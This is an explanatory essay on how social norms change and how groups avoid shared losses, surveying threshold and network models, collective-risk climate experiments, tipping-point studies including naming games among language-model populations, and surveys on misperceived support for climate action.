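The political scientist Michael Chwe studied how common knowledge depends on who talks to whom. Suppose four people will each join a protest only if at least three take part, and each knows only the views of the people they talk to. If they stand in a ring and talk to the neighbour on either side, each knows of three willing people, counting themselves, yet nobody joins. Anna, for example, knows that her neighbour Ben is willing, but she doesn't know about Carl, on Ben's other side. If Carl were unwilling, Ben could not be sure of a third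 protester and would stay at home, so Anna cannot count on Ben. If three of the four all talked to one another, those three would join, even with no more links than the ring has. Public ceremonies, broadcasts and mass meetings can create common knowledge in far larger groups.

An event can also affect expectations long after it happens. In *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, Acemoglu and Jackson modelled generations of people who have only private information about most past behaviour but all observe a few prominent acts. Low cooperation tends to persist because each generation expects it, but a visible leader who cooperates can change what later generations expect.

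### Networks and committed minorities

Most people react more to their own contacts than to the population as a whole. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 of 100 people rioting and stays out. If this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the weighted share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Friendship can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's group simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result for most settings was a single rioter instead of 100.

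Clusters can protect a new norm while it is rare. If the people of one village all hunt stag and have 80 percent of their contacts with each other, their average payoff is 3.2 even if nobody outside the village hunts stag, which is more than the 3 they would get from hunting hare. But outsiders who have only a few contacts in the village still do better with hare, so the norm survives without spreading.

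Whether a change spreads depends on the tipping point. In a ring of hunters, each hunts in turn with the neighbour on either side. If two neighbours switch to hare, the next hunter along has one partner of each kind. Under the original payoffs, stag is not worth hunting when only half of a hunter's partners hunt it, so that hunter switches too, and hare spreads around the ring. The improved payoffs described earlier lowered the tipping point to a quarter, so two neighbouring stag hunters would then spread stag in the same way. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network if everyone errs at the same rate.

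A committed minority, whose members follow the new norm whatever others do, can start a change that would otherwise depend on chance. If everyone else has the same tipping point and sees the whole population, the minority has to be larger than that tipping point. If tipping points vary, the minority can be much smaller. For example, if they follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, fewer than 1 percent of people follow the new norm when no one is committed to it. If 3 percent of the population become committed, participation stops at about 5 percent, but if 4 percent do, nearly everyone ends up following the norm.

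Limited information can have the same effect. Suppose everyone would like to do what most people do, but each person meets only three others at random and does what at least two of them do. If 10 percent of the population is committed to the new norm, the share following it settles at about 17 percent. If 12 percent is committed, the others occasionally meet at least two followers among their three, and each convert makes such meetings more likely, until the whole population has switched. The critical committed share is one ninth. It rises towards a half as people observe more of the population before deciding, so experimenters will not find one percentage that applies everywhere.

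### The risk of a shared loss

Norms about public goods are harder to change than conventions, because people can be tempted to free-ride even after most others have switched. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) examines whether the threat of a disaster could overcome this temptation. In the model, people meet in groups and contribute either a fixed part of what they have or nothing. If too few contribute, there is some probability, called the risk, that everyone in the group loses whatever they have left. People then tend to copy those who did better.

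In the main example, groups have six members, contributing costs a tenth of a person's wealth, and three contributors are enough. A contribution pays for itself only when exactly two of the other five contribute, since only then does it prevent the loss. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, this happens with probability 10*x*²(1 − *x*)³. Cooperation therefore spreads when that probability multiplied by the risk exceeds 0.1, which gives these results:

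| Risk of loss if the group fails | Share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread | Share at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 74% |
| 75% | 15% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 25% | Cooperation dies out | – |

Cooperation never becomes universal because an extra contribution is wasted once most groups are safely above the target. Random errors help cooperation in this model, unlike in the stag hunt. When the risk was high, a simulated population of 50 had a majority of cooperators most of the time, whatever share it started with, because a few chance contributions could get it past the low barrier to cooperation.

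Small groups did better because each member was more likely to be decisive. If half the group must contribute, a member is decisive at most 44 percent of the time in a group of four and at most 12 percent in a group of 48. Contributing a tenth of one's wealth can therefore be worthwhile when the risk is above 23 percent in the small group, but only when it is above 86 percent in the large one. Networks in which a few people belonged to many groups also raised cooperation.

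Santos and Pacheco suggested that many regional climate agreements might work better than world summits. Their model gives this only limited support, because each group in it can avert its own loss, but a region that meets its emissions target still suffers from everyone else's emissions. The suggestion better fits local floods, water shortages, or regional agreements that add up to a global cut.

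The benefit of high risk also depends on whether people perceive it and know what would avert it. The economist Tavoni called uncertainty an important caveat to the model's optimism. When people think the risk is low, institutions may have to supply the incentive. In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (2025), groups that voted on whether to reward contributors or punish free riders cooperated more than groups under earlier designs, especially at low risk. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets cooperation change the risk and the cost of contributing. In that model, cooperation can be stable at low risk if contributing costs very little, but a population can always end up with universal free riding, maximum risk and maximum cost.

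### Power, unequal stakes and opposition

Together the models suggest that a large population can abandon a norm without central enforcement if some people will change alone, each change prompts enough others to keep the process going, and those who change early don't lose too much. People must also be able to see one another change. For a public good, each contribution must still make enough difference to be worth making. Where the process would otherwise stall, a public event can get many people to change at once, but only if they would gain from changing together.

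Opponents can change the same conditions to prevent collective action. In Granovetter's first crowd, arresting the instigator prevents all 100 people from acting. A government can also raise everyone's threshold by punishing the first protesters, or ban meetings so that people never learn how many others agree. The models usually treat thresholds as given, and Granovetter said he did not try to explain where they come from. Cascade models nevertheless became one of the most popular explanations of the Arab Spring (Slee 2012, *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*).

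Opponents may be as committed as reformers. In the example where people follow the majority of three others, suppose 20 percent of the population will keep the old norm whatever happens. The new norm then spreads to more than half the population only if its own committed followers also exceed 20 percent, almost twice the share that was enough without committed opponents.

Most of these models also assume that everyone has the same weight and the same stakes. But in the figures Smyrniotis cites, China produced 33 percent of carbon emissions and the United States 12 percent, so much of the problem could remain even if a majority of countries changed their behavior. And when a small elite profits from a norm, its members would lose from a change even if everyone switched, so reassurance that others will switch won't persuade them. They have to be outvoted, compensated or compelled.

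## Laboratory experiments on avoiding a shared loss

The game in Santos and Pacheco's model began as an experiment, reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared "climate account" and then saw what the others had put in. The players were anonymous and could not talk. If the account held at least €120 at the end, they all took home the money they had kept. If it held less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all of that money, depending on the group. They knew the target and the probability from the start, and nobody got a contribution back.

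If everyone gives €2 per round, the group collects exactly €120 and each player keeps €20. Ten groups played at each probability.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each player's payoff if all give €20 | Average payoff if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 percent, a group does better by giving nothing, so it makes sense that none of these groups reached the target. At 50 percent, a player who cares only about average winnings would be indifferent between meeting the target and giving nothing. The failures at 90 percent are harder to explain, since success was worth five times as much as giving nothing. Groups at 90 percent put in about €118 on average, and several narrowly failed, which left their members with lower expected winnings than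 if they had failed by a wide margin. If a group stops at €114, its members have an average of €21 left and a 10 percent chance of keeping it, for an expected €2.10, about half of what they could have expected by giving nothing.

At this risk, everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium, but so is any division of the €120 in which nobody pays more than €36. Players therefore have to guess how much the others will give, and each can earn more by giving less if somebody else makes up the difference.

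Later groups have often done better. In *Investing into climate change mitigation despite the risk of failure*, Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) ran the game online with American adults. When missing the target carried a 90 percent risk of loss, 93 percent of groups reached it. The difference might be because players had only about $4 each at stake, or because their contributions bought real carbon offsets. In other versions, a risk of between 10 and 40 percent remained even if the group reached the target, and about nine in ten groups still reached it.

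### An uncertain threshold

The players in these games knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid the loss, but people facing real dangers rarely do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effects of uncertainty about the size of the loss and about the threshold that triggers it.

In one experiment, 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money. Players bought chips only once, after each had proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither the proposal nor the pledge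 was binding.

In some groups, after the players had made their decisions, a spinning wheel set the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both. Each condition had ten groups.

| Loss per player | Threshold | Average pledged per group | Average bought per group | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 147 | 151 | 8 |
| €10–20 | 150 | 144 | 156 | 10 |
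| €15 | 100–200 | 158 | 77 | 0 |
| €10–20 | 100–200 | 155 | 80 | 0 |

Players did no worse when they did not know the size of the loss. When they did not know the threshold, they pledged slightly more but bought only about half as many chips as when they knew it. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four faced a risk of at least 80 percent. Only two of the groups that knew the threshold failed to avoid the loss, each because one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

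The incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 135 chips. The tenth can reach the threshold by buying 15 chips for €6, and will otherwise lose €15. Buying them is the best reply, so this is a coordination game like the stag hunt. It is still a coordination game if the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20, because even a €10 loss is larger than the €6 needed to prevent it.

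If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, however, the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because no single player's chips are decisive. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Including the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, while the ten players together gain €2. The group does best if everyone buys all 20 chips, but a player who then bought none would be €7 better off.

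How much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to fail depends on the payoffs. A chip is worth €15 divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds, plus €0.05, which equals its €1 price when the range is about 15.8 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted that cooperation would fail for wider ranges, and tested ranges both above and below this width.

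| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a threshold between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When the range was just five chips wider on each side, every group suffered the loss. The players' honesty also changed with their incentives, although they all came from the same student population.

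Both articles give the same figures for a threshold of exactly 150 and for the range from 100 to 200, so they probably report the same sessions rather than independent results. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) offers separate support from a different design. Forty groups of six played a ten-round game with pledges, and players whose group missed the threshold lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Uncertainty again undermined cooperation. An early warning that narrowed the uncertainty to within 10 percent of the threshold helped, though not reliably, while a warning accurate only to within 30 percent did not help.

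An uncertain danger may still motivate people more than no danger. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups bought an average of 77 chips when the threshold for the loss was uncertain, compared with 49 when there was no threshold. But the loss was certain below 100 chips, so the extra 28 did not protect the average group from it.

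Uncertainty about a threshold can come from misinformation as well as from nature, as *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) points out. If so, opponents of collective action can weaken cooperation just by widening the range of thresholds that people consider plausible, without persuading anyone that the danger is unreal.

### Unequal players, promises and larger groups

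In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues returned to the six-player game with a 50 percent risk and made some players richer than others. A computer made everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it took €2 per round from each player. In the unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three. This left the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" with €40 when they began making their own choices, although both kinds of group had collected €36 by then. After the third and seventh rounds, players in some groups could also announce how much they planned to give.

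If everyone in an unequal group gave €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would end up with €26 and a poor one with €14. A poor player could expect the same €14 on average by giving nothing, so had no financial reason to accept an equal split.

Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. With announcements, the numbers rose to seven and six. The samples are small, so even the larger increase, from two groups to six, has about an 8.5 percent probability of being matched or exceeded by chance if announcements had no effect.

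The unequal groups that failed fell short mainly because their rich players gave too little. In the groups that succeeded, rich and poor players each gave about €20 over the whole game, including what the computer took. In the groups that failed, the poor gave €18.17 on average and the rich only €12.83. Rich players in successful groups had already given more in the first free round, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failed groups. Part of this link is arithmetic, since a generous start leaves less to collect, but it also fits what players said about fairness. In a survey afterwards, 90 percent of the poor and 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more.

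A group can avoid the shared loss even if its richer members don't pay their share. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poorer players contributed more than their share in another version of the game.

Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, tested communication in groups of different sizes, again with a 50 percent risk. The 351 players, students in Kunming, China, had to contribute an average of two units each per round. Between rounds, players in about half the groups could answer up to five yes-or-no questions about their mood and expectations, and the rest of their group saw the answers.

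| Players in the group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

The percentages for the two larger group sizes are rough because each is based on only eight groups. Still, the decline with group size agrees with Santos and Pacheco's model, in which each member of a larger group is less likely to decide the outcome.

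Communication also changed how groups behaved when they fell behind. Most failing groups that could not communicate gave up and let the shortfall grow. Groups that could communicate kept paying, and those that failed usually ended just short of the target. Falling just short costs more than giving up early, as in the near misses of 2008, so encouragement helps only if the group reaches the target.

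Wang and colleagues sorted the players into free riders (who often gave nothing), cooperators (who mostly gave two units) and altruists (who mostly gave four). Groups that could communicate had fewer free riders. The remaining free riders did not increase their contributions as failure approached, and the other two types made up the difference.

### Free riders and elected representatives

Governments, unlike these students, negotiate on behalf of voters. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) divided each group of 18 into six "countries" of three. A representative from each country contributed on behalf of all three players, towards a target of €360. The groups played three games with a 90 percent risk, and after each of the first two, each country could re-elect or replace its representative.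 Other groups of six and of 18 played without representatives for comparison.

In the first game, 33 percent of the groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 60 percent of the ordinary groups of six. The experimenters had picked these first representatives at random, so the difference came from the role, not from the kind of person who gets elected. The representatives whom voters re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those they voted out. In 34 of the 42 cases in which voters re-elected a representative who had given less than a fair share, that person did so again in the next game.

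Yet success across all the conditions rose from 40 percent in the first game to 67 percent in the third, mainly because players who gave at least their fair share began to give more. If a fair player has €20 left and the group is €4 short in the last round, paying the €4 leaves €16 for certain, while refusing leaves an expected €2. A free rider can therefore hold out and expect fair players to cover the shortfall, which is why the article calls such players extortioners. They earned more than fair players in every game. But extortion is harder in a large group, and in the groups of 18 without representatives, fair players did not reliably cover the shortfall.

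In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti tested whether earlier losses would make free riders contribute more, in an experiment with 540 students in early 2023. In some groups, every player lost money whenever the group was behind schedule after the second, fourth, sixth or eighth round. Each loss was £1 in one version, and the losses grew from £1 to £16 in another. Contributions rose before these deadlines and fell afterwards, and the groups reached the final target no more often than groups without the early losses. The label "extortioner" is too strong, because it covers anyone who gave less than £20, including players who may not have planned to pressure the others. But the result suggests that shared early losses don't discipline free riders, since players who paid their share lose just as much.

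### Punishment and the weakest link

In the collective-risk dilemma, a player can punish a free rider only by letting the whole group fail. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested punishment aimed at individuals, using an ordinary public goods game with four players. Each token that a player contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the contributor 0.6 but raised the group's total by 0.6. Without punishment, contributions declined from round to round. When players could pay to reduce the earnings of particular members, contributions rose and stayed high. This happened even when players never met the same people twice, so punishers could not benefit from any later improvement in the behaviour of those they punished.

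Irwin concluded in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* that cooperators should be able to punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. Trade penalties, as in Nordhaus's climate club, give states a similar option. But large states can retaliate, which players in the basic experiment could not do. When Gächter and two colleagues ran the game in 16 cities around the world, players in some cities punished generous contributors as well as free riders, which weakened or cancelled the benefit of punishment.

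Punishment addresses the temptation to free ride, but groups can fail even when no one is tempted. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on a weakest-link game, in which each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. Students' earnings rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell with their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

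Every player prefers the outcome in which the whole group chooses 7, and nobody gains by being the only one to choose something else. But within a few rounds the lowest choice in every large group was 1, and most of the other players lowered their choices to match. Pairs who stayed together usually reached 7. As in the stag hunt with ten hunters, it is much harder to count on everyone in a large group. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* lists flood control, invasive species and tax policy coordination among problems with this structure.

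### From students to states

These experiments are a poor guide to how often states will succeed. With the same 90 percent risk and the same target, the share of groups that succeeded ranged from half in the 2008 experiment to 93 percent in an online one. The experiments are better at showing which changes help or hurt. The harm from uncertainty about the threshold is the best supported of these results, because theory predicted it in advance and it appeared in two different games.

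The dividing line of 15.8 chips does not apply directly to the real world, because it depends on how large the loss is relative to the cost of preventing it. If missing the threshold cost each player €150 instead of €15, the line would move to about 158 chips, and players would still face a coordination game even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. In theory, states could therefore cooperate against a sufficiently terrible danger despite great uncertainty, provided that each expects to suffer enough of the damage itself. This remains untested, because no experiment can impose such a loss on students.

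Barrett and Dannenberg applied their model to climate change using an estimate that the polar ice sheets could tip when atmospheric carbon dioxide reaches between 350 and 550 parts per million. This rough application suggested that countries would do best collectively by staying at 350 but could be expected to pass 550. They acknowledged that a real application would need more sophisticated estimates. Better science might narrow the range, but they warned that early signs of a tipping point may come too late for countries to avoid it by cutting emissions.

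Tavoni and colleagues also urged caution, because much climate damage arrives gradually rather than at a single threshold, and because the losses fall unequally, whereas the players in these games all face the same risk. Farjam and colleagues added that their game lasted about ten minutes, while climate policy takes decades.

In Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, groups played one round a day for 28 days. When researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 to see whether the Covid-19 pandemic had changed people's behaviour, contributions and success rates were much the same. Delay matters more when somebody else receives the benefit. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version in which groups that reached the target earned a bonus of €45 per player. Groups did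 worse if the bonus came weeks later, and every group failed if the money went into planting trees for future generations.

States also have advantages over anonymous students playing a ten-round game. They can negotiate for years, inspect one another and write treaties that change the payoffs. The representatives in Milinski's 2016 experiment are the closest match to negotiators, but each answered to only two other people.

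Newer variants mostly change the players or the messages they receive. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) asks small online groups to prevent a fictional flood, and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives language models the rules of the 2008 game. Both still tell players the exact target, but climate negotiators have no exact target, and nobody has yet established one for advanced AI.

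## Experiments and surveys on how norms change

Models show that tipping points can exist, but not where they lie for real people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a tipping point among 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, a computer paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face. If the names matched, both earned money, and if not, both lost some. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know how many others were playing. Nobody earned anything extra if the whole group agreed, but every group soon settled on a single name.

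The researchers then brought in confederates who used the same new name in every round, whatever their partners did. In five groups, these confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members. The old name survived in all five, and on average 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new one by the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the ordinary players switched. One of these groups had just one more confederate than a comparable group that kept the old name.

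The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, so the tipping point for this task probably lies between 21 and 25 percent. That is well above the 10 percent that some earlier models predicted.

The tipping point depends on how many past meetings people remember. In the researchers' model, each player uses whichever name came up more often in their recent meetings. A memory of 9 to 13 meetings fitted the players best and correctly predicted 80 percent of their choices. With a memory of 12 meetings, the model's tipping point in a large population is 24.3 percent. With a memory of three, as in the earlier example, it is 11 percent. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) gives a tipping point of about 31 percent for a memory of 25 meetings. By the same rule, a memory of 100 meetings would raise it to about 39 percent.

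Centola and colleagues stressed that 25 percent is not a universal value. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) models people who talk in groups instead of pairs, and finds that a very small minority can be enough to overturn a convention if people have only a limited propensity to change their views. The players in Centola's experiment also had no reason to prefer one name to the other, whereas most of the norms that reformers want to change have defenders, or carry penalties for the people who abandon them first.

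### When leaving a norm is costly

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) used no confederates and made change desirable but expensive to start. They divided 1,020 students in California into 54 "societies", most with 20 members. In each round, randomly matched partners chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, which became the norm. Then, one at a time and in random order, players began to earn more from green, until nearly all did. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the society who had chosen the other colour.

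Let *b* be the extra reward for choosing green and *p* the largest possible penalty, and suppose that the penalty is *p* times the share of people choosing the other colour. If a share *x* of the society chooses green, a player who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *x* and then pays *p*(1 − *x*), for an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *x*)². A player who chooses blue can expect to pay *px*². Green is the better choice if *b* is larger than the difference between the two, which is *p*(1 − 2*x*). The tipping point is therefore

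*x* = 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

The tipping point is 43 percent if *b* is 14 percent of *p*, and falls to 30 percent if *b* rises to 40 percent of *p*. Some players will switch earlier because they think their example will speed up the change. Allowing for this, the researchers predicted that societies would almost always abandon blue if the tipping point was below 35 percent, and that the chance of change would fall quickly to zero above it. They ran nine versions of the experiment, with six societies in each.

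| Version | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
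| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four versions. The researchers had fitted some of its parameters to the data, which makes the result look better than it is, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half of the versions and tested it on the others.

According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, no more than 20 percent of players in the baseline societies ever chose green at the same time, even when nearly everyone would have been better off if all had switched from blue. Letting players set the penalty for mismatches made matters worse. Those who still preferred blue chose high penalties first, and players who preferred green then did the same because failed attempts at change were costing them money. People were especially likely to raise the penalty right after a costly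 mismatch.

Faster news of others' choices did not help much either. It made players less likely to try green in the first place, because anyone thinking of switching quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue. A prize for the earliest supporters of the winning colour led a group of players to switch early in all six societies, but in three of them too few others followed. Most people who switched early would have earned more if everybody had kept choosing blue. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than other players.

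The effect of the poll is more surprising. Every player knew how quickly preferences were changing, so they could already work out that most people had come to prefer green. The poll therefore probably worked in the same way as a public announcement in the stag hunt, by giving everyone an occasion to switch together. With only six societies in each version, the exact success rates are uncertain. (VoxEU also reports ten successes in 12 for the poll and the public information combined, where the working paper has nine.)

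An occasion of this kind may be less useful if the change is a long way off. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which a delay between supporting a change and the change itself kept unpopular norms in place. Talking helped people coordinate on what to do now, but not on what to do later, when it was uncertain whether the norm would change at all.

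### Norms that signal loyalty

People may refuse to adopt a new behaviour associated with an opposing group, even when they are paid to switch. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022), 805 Americans in 68 groups played a similar game in the weeks around the 2020 presidential election. Each group consisted entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans, although the players did not know this. Partners earned 200 points each if they made the same choice and 50 each if they did not.

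Once a group had a norm, the researchers offered about half of its members 350 points for making the other choice, whatever their partners did. The rest kept the original payoffs, but they too would do better to switch if everyone who got the offer did. Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, while others chose between images of a triumphant Donald Trump and a triumphant Joe Biden, with the same payoffs.

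| Options | Targeted players who chose the new option at the end | Other players who did |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral symbols | 94% | 76% |
| Partisan images | 66% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the people offered the higher payoff. With partisan images, about a third of the targeted players gave up at least 150 points per round to stay with their own candidate. That left too few followers of the new norm to persuade the others, and the groups stayed divided until the end.

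The researchers described the link between choice and identity as trivial, and its effect on payoffs was trivial. But pictures of the two candidates during a bitter election may be about as divisive as labels can get, so the effect on an ordinary norm might be smaller. Players who felt more hostile to the other party were less willing to switch, which suggests that the images drew on existing loyalties. Attitudes to climate policy are part of party loyalty in the United States, and Ehret and colleagues point to Americans who modify their vehicles to emit more smoke to show contempt for people who drive hybrids. The researchers suggest weakening the link between a behaviour and identity before promoting the behaviour, but they knew of little evidence on whether this works.

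### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the naming game with language models in place of people. Their main runs used populations of 24 copies of the same model. In each meeting, two copies each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy received a record of its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a population.

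Every population eventually settled on one letter, after about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Chance alone did not determine which letter won. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Meta's Llama 3.1 chose between them almost evenly in its first meeting. By the third, it chose M about 56 percent of the time, and the preference grew from there. Testing a single copy would not have revealed this bias.

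The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 percent. This share depended on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

These results support the general logic of the naming game by showing that conventions and tipping points can arise from repeated meetings and a short memory, among agents that have no reputation to protect. But we cannot infer from them how large a minority would be needed to change a convention among people, because the populations consisted of copies with the same quirks, whereas human groups are mixed. Ashery and colleagues did not treat the models as stand-ins for people, and they warned that the biases they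 found might be specific to language models.

Tests with other models have also given inconsistent figures. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models changed convention when the minority reached 20 percent, and five needed 30 percent or more. Two others did not change at any share tested, and two more never formed a convention. Some models' training data may also have included accounts of the human experiments.

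People and language models increasingly share workplaces and online communities, so mixed groups may matter more than groups of only people or only models. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that the outcome did not change steadily as the share of AI agents in a group rose. Researchers therefore can't predict what a mixed group will do by averaging results from all-human and all-AI groups.

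### What people believe about each other

Players in the California experiment could work out what other people wanted, but in everyday life people often guess wrong. After a confusing lecture, for example, each student may stay quiet because nobody else is asking questions, and conclude that the others understood. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others do not share it. Preference falsification, described earlier, can cause it, since people who hide their views mislead everyone else.

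Such mistakes could matter a great deal for public goods, because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. The economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators and about a third were free riders.

The largest study of these beliefs, *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 129,902 people in 125 countries that account for 92 percent of the world's population and 96 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions. Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 randomly chosen people in most countries, by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones.

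In a worldwide survey, 69 percent of people said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, 86 percent thought people in their country should try to fight it, and 89 percent wanted their government to do more. When asked how many others in their country would be willing to give 1 percent, people in every country guessed too low. The average guess across countries was 43 percent, according to Our World in Data.

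Respondents did not have to give any money when they said they would, so the 69 percent may overstate what people would actually give. Part of the gap could then arise because some respondents guessed what their neighbours would actually do, while the survey counted what the neighbours said they would do. The answers do seem to be somewhat informative about behaviour. In a separate sample of 2,000 Americans, who could each donate up to $450 to a climate charity, those who said they would give 1 percent of their income donated more. However, a one-off donation is very different from a permanent tax.

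### Correcting the beliefs

The best-known evidence that correcting such a belief can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

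The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a small online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. More wives of informed men had also been to an interview, but there was no clear increase in the number who had a job.

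Conditions in Riyadh were unusually favourable. Nearly everyone already supported the change, and the men learned the views of their own neighbours, whose disapproval they had most reason to fear. A man could also act on what he learned without waiting for anyone else, and his household would receive the extra income.

Results for climate change have been weaker. In an earlier experiment, the four economists who ran the global survey told people in the United States how many Americans try to fight global warming or think that others should. This raised donations to a climate charity somewhat, mostly among people who were sceptical about the danger. A much larger study, published in 2024 by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu and many colleagues, compared 11 short interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention was to tell participants how many people in their country regard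 climate change as a global emergency. None of the 11 made participants do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted, and several made them do less.

A 2025 study by the psychologist Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the idea with about 3,700 adults in 11 countries. People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, by about 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. Telling them the true figure had almost no effect; at most, it made them slightly more willing to express their own opinion.

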